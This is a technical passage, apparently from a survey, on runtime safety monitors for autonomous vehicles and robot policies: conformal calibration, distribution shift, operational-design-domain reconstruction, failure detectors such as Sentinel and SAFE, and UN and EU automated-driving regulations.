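For an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, this gives 691 runs with K = 1, almost the same as for testing a finished monitor. With a million possible monitors, it gives about 2,070. If the chosen monitor makes some errors in training, the corresponding version of Hoeffding's bound requires about 107,000 runs.

Large trees have many more than a million variants. The biggest tree in Cluitmans's parking experiment had 415 nodes, 207 of which compared one of 25 numbers with a threshold. If each of these nodes could use 100 different thresholds, the formula would require more than 170,000 training examples without an error. Testing the finished tree on fresh runs takes far less data, and the amount doesn't depend on the tree's size.

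### Letting several monitors vote

There is always a chance that training uses unrepresentative runs and produces a poor monitor. In 2023, Torfah's group proposed reducing this risk with an ensemble, a set of monitors whose outputs are combined into one decision. Cluitmans describes two ways to combine the ensemble's decision trees. The first is a majority vote. The second treats the decision as a multi-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose results are learned only by trying them, and takes the action with the least risk.

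The group's theoretical bound on the ensemble's estimated error falls exponentially with the number of monitors and is proportional to the risk of the individual monitors. A simple majority vote illustrates how an exponential fall can arise. If N monitors each err with probability q, which is below 1/2, and their errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2N(1/2 − q)²).

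The exact probabilities are even smaller. When each monitor errs 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong 0.03% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If eleven trees are trained on separate batches of runs, their errors from unlucky batches may be nearly independent. But on the icy road, all eleven receive the same speed and temperature, so they all miss the same 30 cars. Bensalem and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts that help to explain the difference. Estimation error comes from imperfect training, approximation error from the limits of the chosen type of model, and Bayes error from labels that the inputs do not determine. Voting works best against estimation error and cannot reduce Bayes error.

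Torfah's group compared several ensemble methods in a driving study and reported that ensembles had an advantage. The driving system used a network trained to estimate cross-track error from 99,000 pictures, taken in a restricted range of weather and times of day. This one result doesn't establish that ensemble members' errors are independent in other settings. But the final guarantee doesn't require independence, because designers can test the finished ensemble on fresh runs, as they would a single monitor.

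### Conformal prediction

Conformance testing measures the errors of an existing monitor, while conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold to achieve a desired miss rate.

Suppose a monitor gives each window a risk score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. The designers collect calibration runs that ended in a violation and were not used in training. For each run, they record the highest score the monitor gave while the fallback still had time to act. Any threshold up to that score would have raised the alarm in time, and any higher threshold would have missed the violation.

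Say there are four such runs, with scores of 0.62, 0.35, 0.81 and 0.47, and the designers set the threshold at the lowest, 0.35. A fifth run now heads towards a violation. The monitor misses it only if its score is below 0.35, which would make it the lowest of the five. If the new run comes from the same source as the other four, each of the five is equally likely to have the lowest score. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 1/5. With n calibration runs, the same argument gives

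P(miss) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

If the threshold is the k-th lowest score from n runs, the bound on the miss rate is k/(n + 1). With the lowest score as the threshold, 19 runs give a bound of 5%, and 99 runs give 1%. Designers who have 99 runs and accept a 5% bound can use the fifth-lowest score instead. The threshold then depends less on a single strange run and causes fewer false alarms.

The condition on the runs is called exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration runs and the new run is equally probable. Independent runs from one source satisfy it. The guarantee holds however the monitor calculates its scores, even if the monitor is a black box or a badly trained network. But the calibration uses no safe runs, so the guarantee puts no limit on false alarms. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the lowest of 19 calibration scores will be about 0.05, and the monitor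 will raise an alarm on about 95% of safe runs.

### Warnings for drivers and robots

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to warning systems. The method predicts what will happen, such as where the surrounding cars will be, and calculates a safety score from the prediction. It compares this score with the scores of past situations that turned out to be unsafe. For a chosen setting ε, the miss rate is provably at most ε + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of these situations.

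They also prove that very small samples force a monitor to raise many false alarms. If a monitor decides only by ranking the new score among n unsafe examples and guarantees a miss rate of ε, its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (n + 1)ε.

To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with only nine unsafe examples, the monitor must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations. With 19 examples this minimum falls to zero, although the actual false-alarm rate depends on how well the score separates safe situations from unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 examples were enough in practice for a 5% guarantee.

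Their first experiment used recordings of real traffic. The nuScenes data set has 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and one from the company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. An existing program, Trajectron++, predicted the paths of other road users. A situation counted as unsafe if another road user came too close, with more weight on those ahead than on those to the side. The researchers took only one path from each scene to avoid using related examples.

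With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft, the average miss rate over 100 random divisions of the data stayed within the theoretical limit. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. These are good results for such small samples, but the monitor predicted close approaches rather than collisions, which are much rarer. Even a low false-alarm rate can be annoying. If the monitor gives a verdict every 20 seconds, a rate of 0.5% means about one false alarm an hour for each nearby road user.

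In the second experiment, a monitor had to warn when a robot arm was about to fail to pick up an object. With the maximum miss rate set to 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful attempts. With the maximum set to 10%, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. The researchers then replaced the monitor's score with random noise. The miss rate still met the guarantee, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

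The method has an advantage when violations are rare because it uses only unsafe examples. Designers can collect as many of these as they like without matching the share of violations in normal operation. The examples still have to cover the right kinds of violation, because a calibration set of skids on ice gives no guarantee for collisions at junctions.

Splitting a small set of violations into training and calibration sets leaves fewer examples for each. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids the split with a nearest-neighbour method that uses the same examples for both. In its quadcopter test, 25 unsafe flights were enough to enforce a miss rate of 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest that had to reserve 10 of the 25 for calibration could not go below 1/11, or 9.1%. Adding safe flights to the data reduced false alarms while keeping the guarantee,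 which 500 test flights confirmed.

### Forecasts with a margin of error

Conformal prediction can also correct a forecast of the system's motion. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies it to requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time, such as "the altitude must stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps". A run's robustness ρ is again its distance from a violation.

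In the direct version, a neural network forecasts the rest of the run, and the monitor calculates the robustness ρ̂ of that forecast. The designers do the same for each calibration run, where they also know the true ρ, and record by how much the forecast was too optimistic:

R = ρ̂ − ρ.

They sort these n values and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the safety margin C. With 200 runs and δ = 5%, C is the 191st smallest value. The monitor accepts a new run only if ρ̂ is greater than C. If C is 0.5 metres, the monitor accepts a forecast that stays 0.8 metres inside the limit and raises an alarm for one that stays 0.3 metres inside.

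The indirect version puts a margin around the forecast at every future time step and calculates the worst robustness within those margins. This lets an engineer see which part of the requirement is at risk, and when. But all the margins must hold at once, so the permitted error δ is divided equally among the H steps, leaving δ/H for each. With δ = 5% and 200 steps, this requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct version.

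Lindemann and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated F-16 with the altitude requirement above, which covers the next 2 seconds at 100 steps per second. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. Neither version accepted a run that then broke the requirement, and the indirect version was more cautious. The direct version's margin covered the forecast error in 96 of the 100 test runs.

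Another test of the direct version, in CARLA, used two learned controllers that steered a car through a long left turn. One requirement limited the car's distance from the middle of the lane. The other allowed larger deviations if the car soon came back and stayed near the middle for 5 seconds. With 200 calibration runs, the monitor wrongly accepted between 0 and 2 of the 100 test runs for each of the four combinations of controller and requirement. The margin covered the error in 95, 95, 98 and 92 runs. The last figure is below the target of 95, but a correct 95% margin would cover 92 or fewer of 100 runs about one time in eight.

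The same forecasting network worked for both requirements, because only the margin has to change when the requirement does. This helps a manufacturer whose rules change after its vehicles are on the road.

The guarantee ensures that at most 5% of all runs are both accepted and unsafe. If only 3% of runs end in a violation, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on unsafe examples alone. Lindemann and colleagues also fix the time at which the monitor gives its verdict. To keep the same guarantee, a monitor that gives ten verdicts during a run must either limit each to a tenth of the permitted error or use a score that covers the whole run.

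### What an average can hide

The promise of "5% with 19 runs" is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have collected. In reality they collect one set, fix the threshold and keep it. The monitor then has a single true miss rate, which may be higher than 5%. If no two scores are equal, the probability that the true rate exceeds x is

(1 − x)ⁿ.

With 19 runs, there is a 38% chance that the true miss rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. To be 99.9% confident that the rate is below 1%, the designers need 688 calibration violations, the same number as in the test without errors. Conformal prediction therefore needs few runs mainly because its guarantee is weaker.

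Luo and colleagues describe a larger difference, calculating that ordinary statistical methods need a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², while conformal prediction needs only 1/ε. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's bound, which requires more examples than necessary when error rates are small. The zero-error bound also grows as 1/ε, with an additional factor of ln(1/δ), which is about 7 at 99.9% confidence.

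An average can also hide clusters of misses. Exchangeability limits the probability of each miss but allows many to happen at once. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. They looked for clusters by comparing miss rates across their 100 random divisions of the Lyft data, and found little variation. But shuffling the scenes spreads any unusual day or place over both halves of the data, so the comparison could not show whether an event such as a snowstorm would make a whole fleet's monitors fail together.

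Finally, the average may combine good and bad conditions. If a tenth of all violations happen in rain, a monitor that misses half of those and none of the others still has a miss rate of 5%. Designers can calibrate separately for each condition, but each condition then needs its own 19 violations. The 14 combinations of weather and time of day in Luque-Cerpa's lane-keeping study would need 266 violations in total.

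### When the road differs from the simulator

A simulator can produce any number of violations, but the guarantee then applies to runs in the simulator. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, address this by assuming a limit on how much the two can differ. They measure the difference with an f-divergence, a family of distances between probability distributions. The easiest to interpret is the total variation distance. If p and q are the probability densities of runs on the road and in the simulator, it is

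TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

No event can be more probable on the road than in the simulator by more than this amount. If the distance between real and simulated violations is at most s, the conformal bound therefore becomes

P(miss) ≤ 1/(n + 1) + s.

With s = 3%, a guarantee of 5% requires 49 calibration runs instead of 19. With s = 5% or more, no number of runs is enough, and only a monitor that always raises an alarm can meet the guarantee.

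Everyday differences easily reach that size. If it rains in a third of the simulated violations and in 40% of the real ones, and they are otherwise identical, the distance is already 6.7%. When designers know about such a difference, they can do better by giving the rainy calibration runs more weight, and keep a general limit on the distance for differences they cannot describe.

It also matters which runs the distance covers. If violations make up only 1% of runs, a simulator can match the road in 99% of all runs and still rarely produce the kinds of violations that occur on the road. A calibration on simulated violations would then guarantee almost nothing.

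*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), an earlier step in the same line of work, allows for a shift by enlarging the safety margin C according to the assumed distance. In one experiment, only the enlarged margin met the target of covering the forecast error 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to groups of machines, such as a swarm of drones in which one drone deliberately departs from the plan. They tested it in a drone simulator, so the experiments support the mathematics but do not measure the gap between a simulator and real flight.

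Two of their assumptions limit the method's guarantee. The designers must supply the maximum distance, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is often not known exactly in advance. They suggest treating it as an adjustable safety factor, as engineers do in robust control, so the guarantee depends on the designers choosing a large enough value. Their definition also requires that anything impossible in the simulator is impossible on the road. If the simulator contains no pedestrians, the guarantee does not cover accidents with pedestrians, whatever distance the designers choose.

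The forecast error R helps the designers measure the distance, because they can calculate R for every real run, including safe ones. Ordinary driving can therefore show that forecasts are worse on the road than in the simulator, but it provides little information about the rare moments before a violation, which matter most.

Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set whenever conditions change, since the method needs few examples. This requires no estimate of the shift, but it assumes that conditions stay the same afterward. It is practical for failed robot grasps and close approaches in traffic, but guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% for collisions would require records of 19 real collisions.

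A guarantee still needs to allow for the shift from simulation to the road, even if it is cautious in other ways. The probability ranges in the learned models of Skurka and colleagues, for example, account for having too few simulated runs but not for differences between the simulation and the road.

### When alarms change the data

Calibration runs record what happens if nobody reacts to an alarm, but in service somebody does react. Luo and colleagues define the true outcome as the one that would follow without a warning, and leave the effect of warnings to future work.

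The bound on misses still holds for the first alarm in a run, because until that alarm a vehicle with a monitor does exactly what it would have done without one. This assumes that nobody behaves differently because the monitor is there. The assumption fails if a driver trusts the warnings and stops watching the road.

The bound does not cover what happens after the fallback returns control, because the vehicle may then be in a position from which no calibration run started, such as at an angle across two lanes. Designers can also simulate the fallback and the return of control, but the threshold affects where the vehicle ends up, and those positions affect which threshold is right. They would have to adjust the threshold over several rounds of simulation and then test the final version on fresh runs.

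Records from service are even harder to use. Suppose 100 runs would have ended in a violation without braking, the monitor caught 95 of them, and braking prevented all 95. The records contain only the five violations the monitor missed, so its miss rate appears to be 100% instead of 5%. If the designers recalibrated on those five runs, they would lower the threshold to the lowest of five unusually low scores, and false alarms would increase sharply.

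If nobody acts on the alarms, designers can observe whether a violation follows. On a public road, however, a safety driver will intervene when the car heads for a collision, so no one learns whether it would have crashed. Designers must therefore get most of the violations they need for calibration from a simulator, and must make an assumption about how much the simulator differs from the road.

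## What if nobody has written down the operating domain?

The monitors described so far need someone to say which conditions to simulate, test or forbid, and for many learned components nobody can. A company may inherit an old system without its design documents, or buy a robot controller that is supposed to follow any instruction in any kitchen. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) argue that every computing system has a domain that follows from its design, whether or not anyone has defined it. Engineers can try to recover that domain from recordings, or leave it unknown and watch for signs that the current task is failing.

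### Reconstructing the conditions from recordings

The simplest way to reconstruct the domain is to use the lowest and highest recorded values of each quantity as its limits. But if an aircraft flew slowly near the ground and fast at altitude, fast flight near the ground also falls within these limits, even though the records contain no such flight. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the records, reduces this problem but still includes the gaps between groups of records.

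Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the region from many small pieces instead. Their method has six steps:

1. Sort the records into conditions that belong to the domain and conditions known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside records apart for calibration.
2. Merge inside records that differ by less than the resolution of the recording equipment, so that an hour spent in one state does not count thousands of times. The remaining inside records are the anchors.
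3. Place a bell-shaped function around each anchor. It gives any condition x an affinity between 0 and 1, which is highest at the anchor itself.
4. Combine the affinities from all anchors into one number.
5. Check the outside records. If one of them has too high an affinity, narrow the bell that contributes most to it, and repeat until all are below a chosen limit.
6. Use the calibration records to set a threshold by conformal prediction, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of future conditions of the recorded kind.

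If αᵢ(x) is the affinity that anchor i gives to condition x, the combined affinity is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

Three anchors with affinities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 give a combined affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined affinity falls below the threshold. Because the affinity falls smoothly, designers can also set a higher threshold for an early warning.

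The width of each bell depends on how close the neighbouring anchors are. Let d be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢ the distance from anchor i to its own nearest neighbour, measured along one quantity. Apart from a tiny minimum, the variance of the bell along that quantity is

vᵢ = ln(N) · d² · exp(−dᵢ/d).

With 1,000 anchors, the widest bells have a standard deviation of about 2.6 median distances. An anchor five median distances from its nearest neighbour gets a bell with a standard deviation of only about 0.2. An isolated record therefore adds almost nothing to the domain beyond its own position, and regions without data stay outside.

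Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They scored each reconstructed region by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. With 1,000 anchors, the method scored 0.86 on two separate discs and 0.78 on a curved band, while the convex hull scored 0.49 and 0.34. Older statistical methods separated inside from outside points about as well in two dimensions. The new method's advantage is that the same records always produce the same region, whatever their order, which makes it easier to use as evidence for certification.

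Results were worse with more dimensions. In a five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the region included 86% of the test points outside the true domain. Calibrating the threshold helps a great deal, because the threshold can then be very close to 1. In a separate test on three domains, one of them five-dimensional, calibrated thresholds excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points.

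The researchers then used data for preliminary versions of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They set a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of conditions like the recorded ones. More than 99% of the test conditions inside the region belonged to the known domain. But the region contained only 59% of the known domain's test conditions for the vertical version and 46% for the horizontal one.

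The recorded states left much of the domain uncovered, while the test conditions were spread widely over it. So a monitor can stay within the 10% limit on familiar flights and still raise alarms in half of the conditions the system was designed for. This errs on the side of caution, but an operator who starts flying new routes would notice the extra alarms immediately.

### Dense data and safe conditions

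Christensen and colleagues state that their method finds where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, so unsafe conditions in the recordings stay inside the domain.

One of their experiments shows how much depends on the sorting in step 1. They declared states in the vertical domain off limits if two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. About a tenth of all recorded states met both conditions. Without that declaration, the method would have counted 62,192 near encounters as evidence that such states belong to the domain. When the researchers used these states as outside records, the region wrongly accepted 0.55% of new points from the forbidden part. Without any outside records, it wrongly accepted 4.2%, and the convex hull accepted 54.7%.

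TaxiNet would have the same problem. Recordings from a sunny airport would include many clear afternoons, so the method would place those conditions well inside the domain, even though the aircraft kept leaving the runway in them.

Designers could instead sort the records by outcome, counting a condition as inside only if the system met its specification for the whole prediction horizon afterwards. The method then becomes another way to learn the safe operating region, like decision trees and neural networks. It has the same difficulty with hidden causes such as ice on the road, and someone has to resolve any conflicting labels before running it. The narrowing in step 5 guarantees low affinity only at the recorded outside points, so it gives no assurance about dangers that nobody recorded.

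### Watching the task instead

For general robot policies, even a good set of recordings may not help much. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the pot on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. A written operating domain for such a model would have to cover every instruction, object and room. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, and in 30–60% of attempts at new tasks.

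Monitors for these robots therefore check for signs that the current attempt is failing. The specification requires the robot to complete its task, so a dropped towel counts as a violation even if it harms nobody.

One sign is a robot that keeps changing its mind. Many policies plan a series of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. Sentinel, a monitor that Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, introduced, measures how much the plans disagree where they overlap. A single pair of plans could mislead, because a robot may have two good ways around an obstacle and pick between them at random. Sentinel therefore draws many possible plans at each step, measures the distance D between the old set and the new one, and adds up the results:

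η = Σ D(old plans, new plans), summed over all planning steps so far.

The alarm comes when η exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

If a robot's plans agree with each other, this alarm does not go off, even when the robot puts an object in the wrong place. To catch such failures, Sentinel sends a commercial vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this half of the monitor is suitable only for failures that don't need an immediate response.

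The two halves of the monitor complement each other. In simulations where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, comparing plans alone detected 44% of the failures. The full monitor detected 93%, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. In a real test where a robot had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Ten failures are too few to establish a low miss rate, because a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

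Agia and colleagues also tested monitors that measure how unfamiliar the scene is. The robot had to close boxes of sizes it had not practised on, and it succeeded in 41% of runs. Three of these monitors raised an alarm in every successful run, so Guérin's objection to out-of-distribution detectors applies to robots as well.

FAIL-Detect makes better use of unfamiliarity. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared several scores. The most consistent one came from a network trained on successful demonstrations. The network turns each observation into a list of numbers, z, which looks like random noise from a standard bell curve when the observation is familiar. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger numbers, so the score is the sum of their squares, |z|². The threshold changes during the task because some phases are naturally more irregular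 than others.

Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm. These figures somewhat overstate what a designer could expect, because they use the best score for each task, and a designer would have to choose the score in advance. Thresholds from the familiar setting also sometimes led to alarms in almost every run, including successful ones, when the robot started with a crumpled towel instead of a flat one or had to clean up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or grey one.

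SAFE relies on the finding that the values in the last layer of the policy's network fall in a similar region whenever an attempt is going wrong, even for different tasks. It uses a small separate network, trained on successful and failed runs, to recognise this region. The training needs only one label per run, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. On simulated tasks left out of training, SAFE had a ranking score of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative, 0.54 to 0.62 for the policy's own confidence in its actions, and 0.5 for guessing. On a real robot arm, with 13 tasks and 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each, one version of SAFE again had the best ranking score.

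*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also uses internal values, but breaks them down into features that people can name. In a stove task on a real robot, its best monitor detected 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Its ranking score was 0.84, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1 because there were so few runs. These results are weaker than Sentinel's ten out of ten, but the tasks and policies differ, and both samples are too small to show which monitor is better.

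Sentinel, FAIL-Detect and SAFE all set their thresholds on successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor has no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that one would require calibrating on failed runs. The limit on false alarms can also be weaker than it looks. In the chair test, the threshold came from only 10 successful runs, so the lowest false-alarm rate it could guarantee was 1 in 11. SAFE's threshold came from tasks seen in training, so its guarantee does not extend to the new tasks the monitor was built for.

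### Monitors for a sealed policy

A buyer who cannot access the policy's internals cannot use SAFE. According to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), designers must refit monitors of this kind for every new policy, while monitors that only observe the robot's behaviour work across policies. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also needs internal access, but it does not need failed runs. It checks whether the values in the policy's last layer are unusual compared with the training data, and whether successive plans agree.

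| Monitor | What it observes | Needs failed runs? | Access to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, plan comparison | Many sampled plans per step | No | Repeated queries |
| Sentinel, progress check | Video and task description | No | None |
| FAIL-Detect, best score | Image features and robot state | No | Its image encoder, as tested |
| SAFE | Last-layer values | Yes | Internal values |
| VLA-FAIL | Last-layer values and successive plans | No | Internal values |
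| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Named internal features | Yes | Internal values |

Only the progress check works unchanged on a strict black box. FAIL-Detect could work on one if its designers trained a separate image encoder. Sentinel's plan comparison needs no internal values, but it requires running the policy many times on the same input, which is slow. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for 256 plans, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for their own score.

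A simpler version compares just one old plan with one new one. It works on recorded outputs, as long as the supplier reveals the whole plan and not only the next movement. In the simulations in *SAFE*, it performed worse on average than one version of the SAFE method. On new tasks, in the three settings where both methods apply, its average ranking score was 0.74, against 0.80 for SAFE, though it was slightly ahead in one setting. On tasks from training, the gap was wider, at 0.74 against 0.84.

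Some failures are easier to detect from outside the model. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the movement in the camera images fits the robot's joint positions and recent actions. When the researchers replaced the live images with a frozen one, the monitor brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial. It can also correct milder faults. When the images arrived late, it raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points.

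### Before the failure or during it

Most of these monitors detect failures already under way, and few have been shown to predict them. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, defines lead time as the interval between the alarm and a specified failure event, and points out that the number is meaningless unless both times are known. Many studies report only the time from the start of the run to the alarm. For the chair, this averaged 9.6 seconds, which does not show whether the robot had already failed when the alarm sounded.

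Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. FAIL-Detect's alarms often coincide with a visible event, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. SAFE concludes, based on failure times marked by hand, that some of its alarms may come before the failure, but in its real-robot examples the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped.

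The stove monitor raised its alarms a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. That is useful, but an operator usually stops a robot after noticing something is wrong, so the failure may have begun before the alarm. Simulated runs show the timing better because the simulator records when each failure starts. In those runs, only 7% to 21% of the alarms came before the failure. A version that used the raw internal values gave warning before the failure in 29% to 38% of cases. Some of these early alarms may be luck, since a monitor that raises false alarms in successful runs will also raise a few in runs that later fail.

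Cumulative scores make an alarm's timing harder to interpret. Sentinel's η can only grow, and a failing robot often keeps running until the time limit, so a long run can trigger the alarm just because it is long. In Xu's simulations, the plan comparison nearly always raised its alarm after the average successful run had ended. A plain timer would have detected many of the same failures by then, so studies of such monitors should include a timer as a baseline.

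Researchers have begun to design monitors specifically to predict failures. The survey of reward models describes a monitor trained to flag the last 15 steps before a failure, and *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of the actions the robot is about to take. How much early warning matters depends on the fallback. A late alarm is still useful when a robot has dropped a towel, because the robot can stop and pick it up, but it comes too late to help if the robot has dropped a glass of water.

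### Extending the domain after deployment

A monitor built from recordings will keep raising alarms about harmless new conditions unless someone updates it. *Into the Unknown* (2020) proposes active monitoring, in which a person judges unfamiliar cases and the monitor then accepts cases like those the person approved. In Christensen's method, each approved condition could become a new anchor.

The monitor may accept too many inputs, because a person can usually tell what a picture shows but not necessarily whether the network can handle it. A pilot asked about a picture from one of TaxiNet's clear afternoons would recognise an ordinary runway and approve it, whether or not the network could handle it.

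Outcomes are better evidence than opinions, but there have to be many of them. If 3% of cars slide on a certain kind of cold road, there is a 54% chance that 20 drives will pass without a slide and the road will seem safe. Small steps can also add up. If each approval raises a drone's accepted height by 2 metres, ten approvals raise it from 50 metres to 70, a change that everyone might have rejected if it had been proposed all at once.

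Weyns and Andersson outline a system that extends its own domain. When it detects a condition it was not built for, it goes to a safe state, then searches a catalogue of software for a component that covers the new condition and installs it. They describe parts of this design as speculative. Unlike active monitoring, the design changes the system itself, as retraining did with TaxiNet. Teaching only TaxiNet's monitor to accept clear afternoons would have stopped the alarms, but the aircraft would still have run off the runway.

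Recalibration carries a similar risk. FAIL-Detect raised too many alarms about unfamiliar towels, and Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by setting the threshold on successful runs from the new setting. But the robot often moved slowly or jerkily in those runs, and the researchers suggest that some of them should perhaps count as failures. A threshold that lets such movements pass without an alarm will also let them pass when they lead to a real failure.

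Sometimes the change is a fault in the data. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) describe an online shop whose records show a sudden drop in visits by younger customers. The cause could be an advertising campaign aimed at older people, a competitor's sale, or a broken data feed. The statistics look the same in each case. A monitor that automatically accepts the new pattern would hide the broken feed, so an engineer has to check error logs and outside events first.

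Designers can extend the domain more safely by keeping every known violation recorded as outside the domain and repeating the narrowing step after each update, so that no approval brings a known danger back in. In Christensen's artificial tests, narrowing removed at most 5% of the valid conditions previously inside the region. Designers also have to recalibrate the threshold on new runs, because the earlier guarantee applied only to the old monitor.

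## What do regulations require, and how have deployed vehicles done?

On public roads, regulations as well as designers determine what a vehicle does at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD). The requirements depend mainly on whether a person or the system is driving. A driver assistance system steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Under UN rules published on EUR-Lex, an automated driving system can by definition handle everything reasonably expected within its ODD without the driver's help, so only this kind of system may let the driver stop paying attention. It must therefore detect by itself when it is about to leave the ODD.

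### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

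When the system can no longer continue, the regulation prescribes this sequence:

1. The system issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over. If it knows of the event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point without the driver's help. For an unexpected event, such as bad weather or roadworks, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it.
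2. The car's built-in displays stop showing anything unrelated to driving, a rule included in the copy on MarkLines.
3. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver.
4. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop. It normally starts no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure it may start immediately.

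At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops after 19 seconds and 524 metres. At 60 km/h, it stops after 14 seconds and about 200 metres.

A map can give the driver 10 seconds' notice of the end of a motorway, but fog is harder to anticipate. A car at 130 km/h that detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead will reach it in 5.5 seconds unless it slows down, and the driver may not have taken over by then. The regulation requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as driving more slowly. But it doesn't specify how quickly the system must detect them, and the driver's 10 seconds start only when the system demands a takeover. The regulation is more precise about other things, such as following distance. In the 2021 text on Lexploria, the minimum is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap from a table.

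### Rules for driverless vehicles and aircraft

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to turn into national law themselves. The earlier Regulation 157 took effect almost seven months after it was adopted. On a similar timetable, Regulation 185 would take effect around January 2027, so it was probably not yet in force in November 2026.

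Regulation 185 requires a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For the Global Technical Regulation, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety case, a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and reporting after deployment. It lists no maximum rate for misses or false alarms. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the new rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

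The EU also has rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 (since amended, according to EUR-Lex). They are unusually explicit about the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer must define the ODD by measurable limits, and the system must recognise those limits, anticipate planned exits, and respond when a condition no longer holds. The regulation also gives an indicative target for the whole system of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation.

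A limit on deaths implies a limit on how often a monitor can miss danger, but not on how often it can raise false alarms. If a vehicle without a monitor would cause one death every 100,000 hours, the monitor and fallback would have to prevent 99 of every 100 deaths to reach the EU's target. Even with a perfect fallback, the monitor could miss at most 1% of the cases that would otherwise be fatal. Proving that with 99.9% confidence would again take 688 such cases without a miss.

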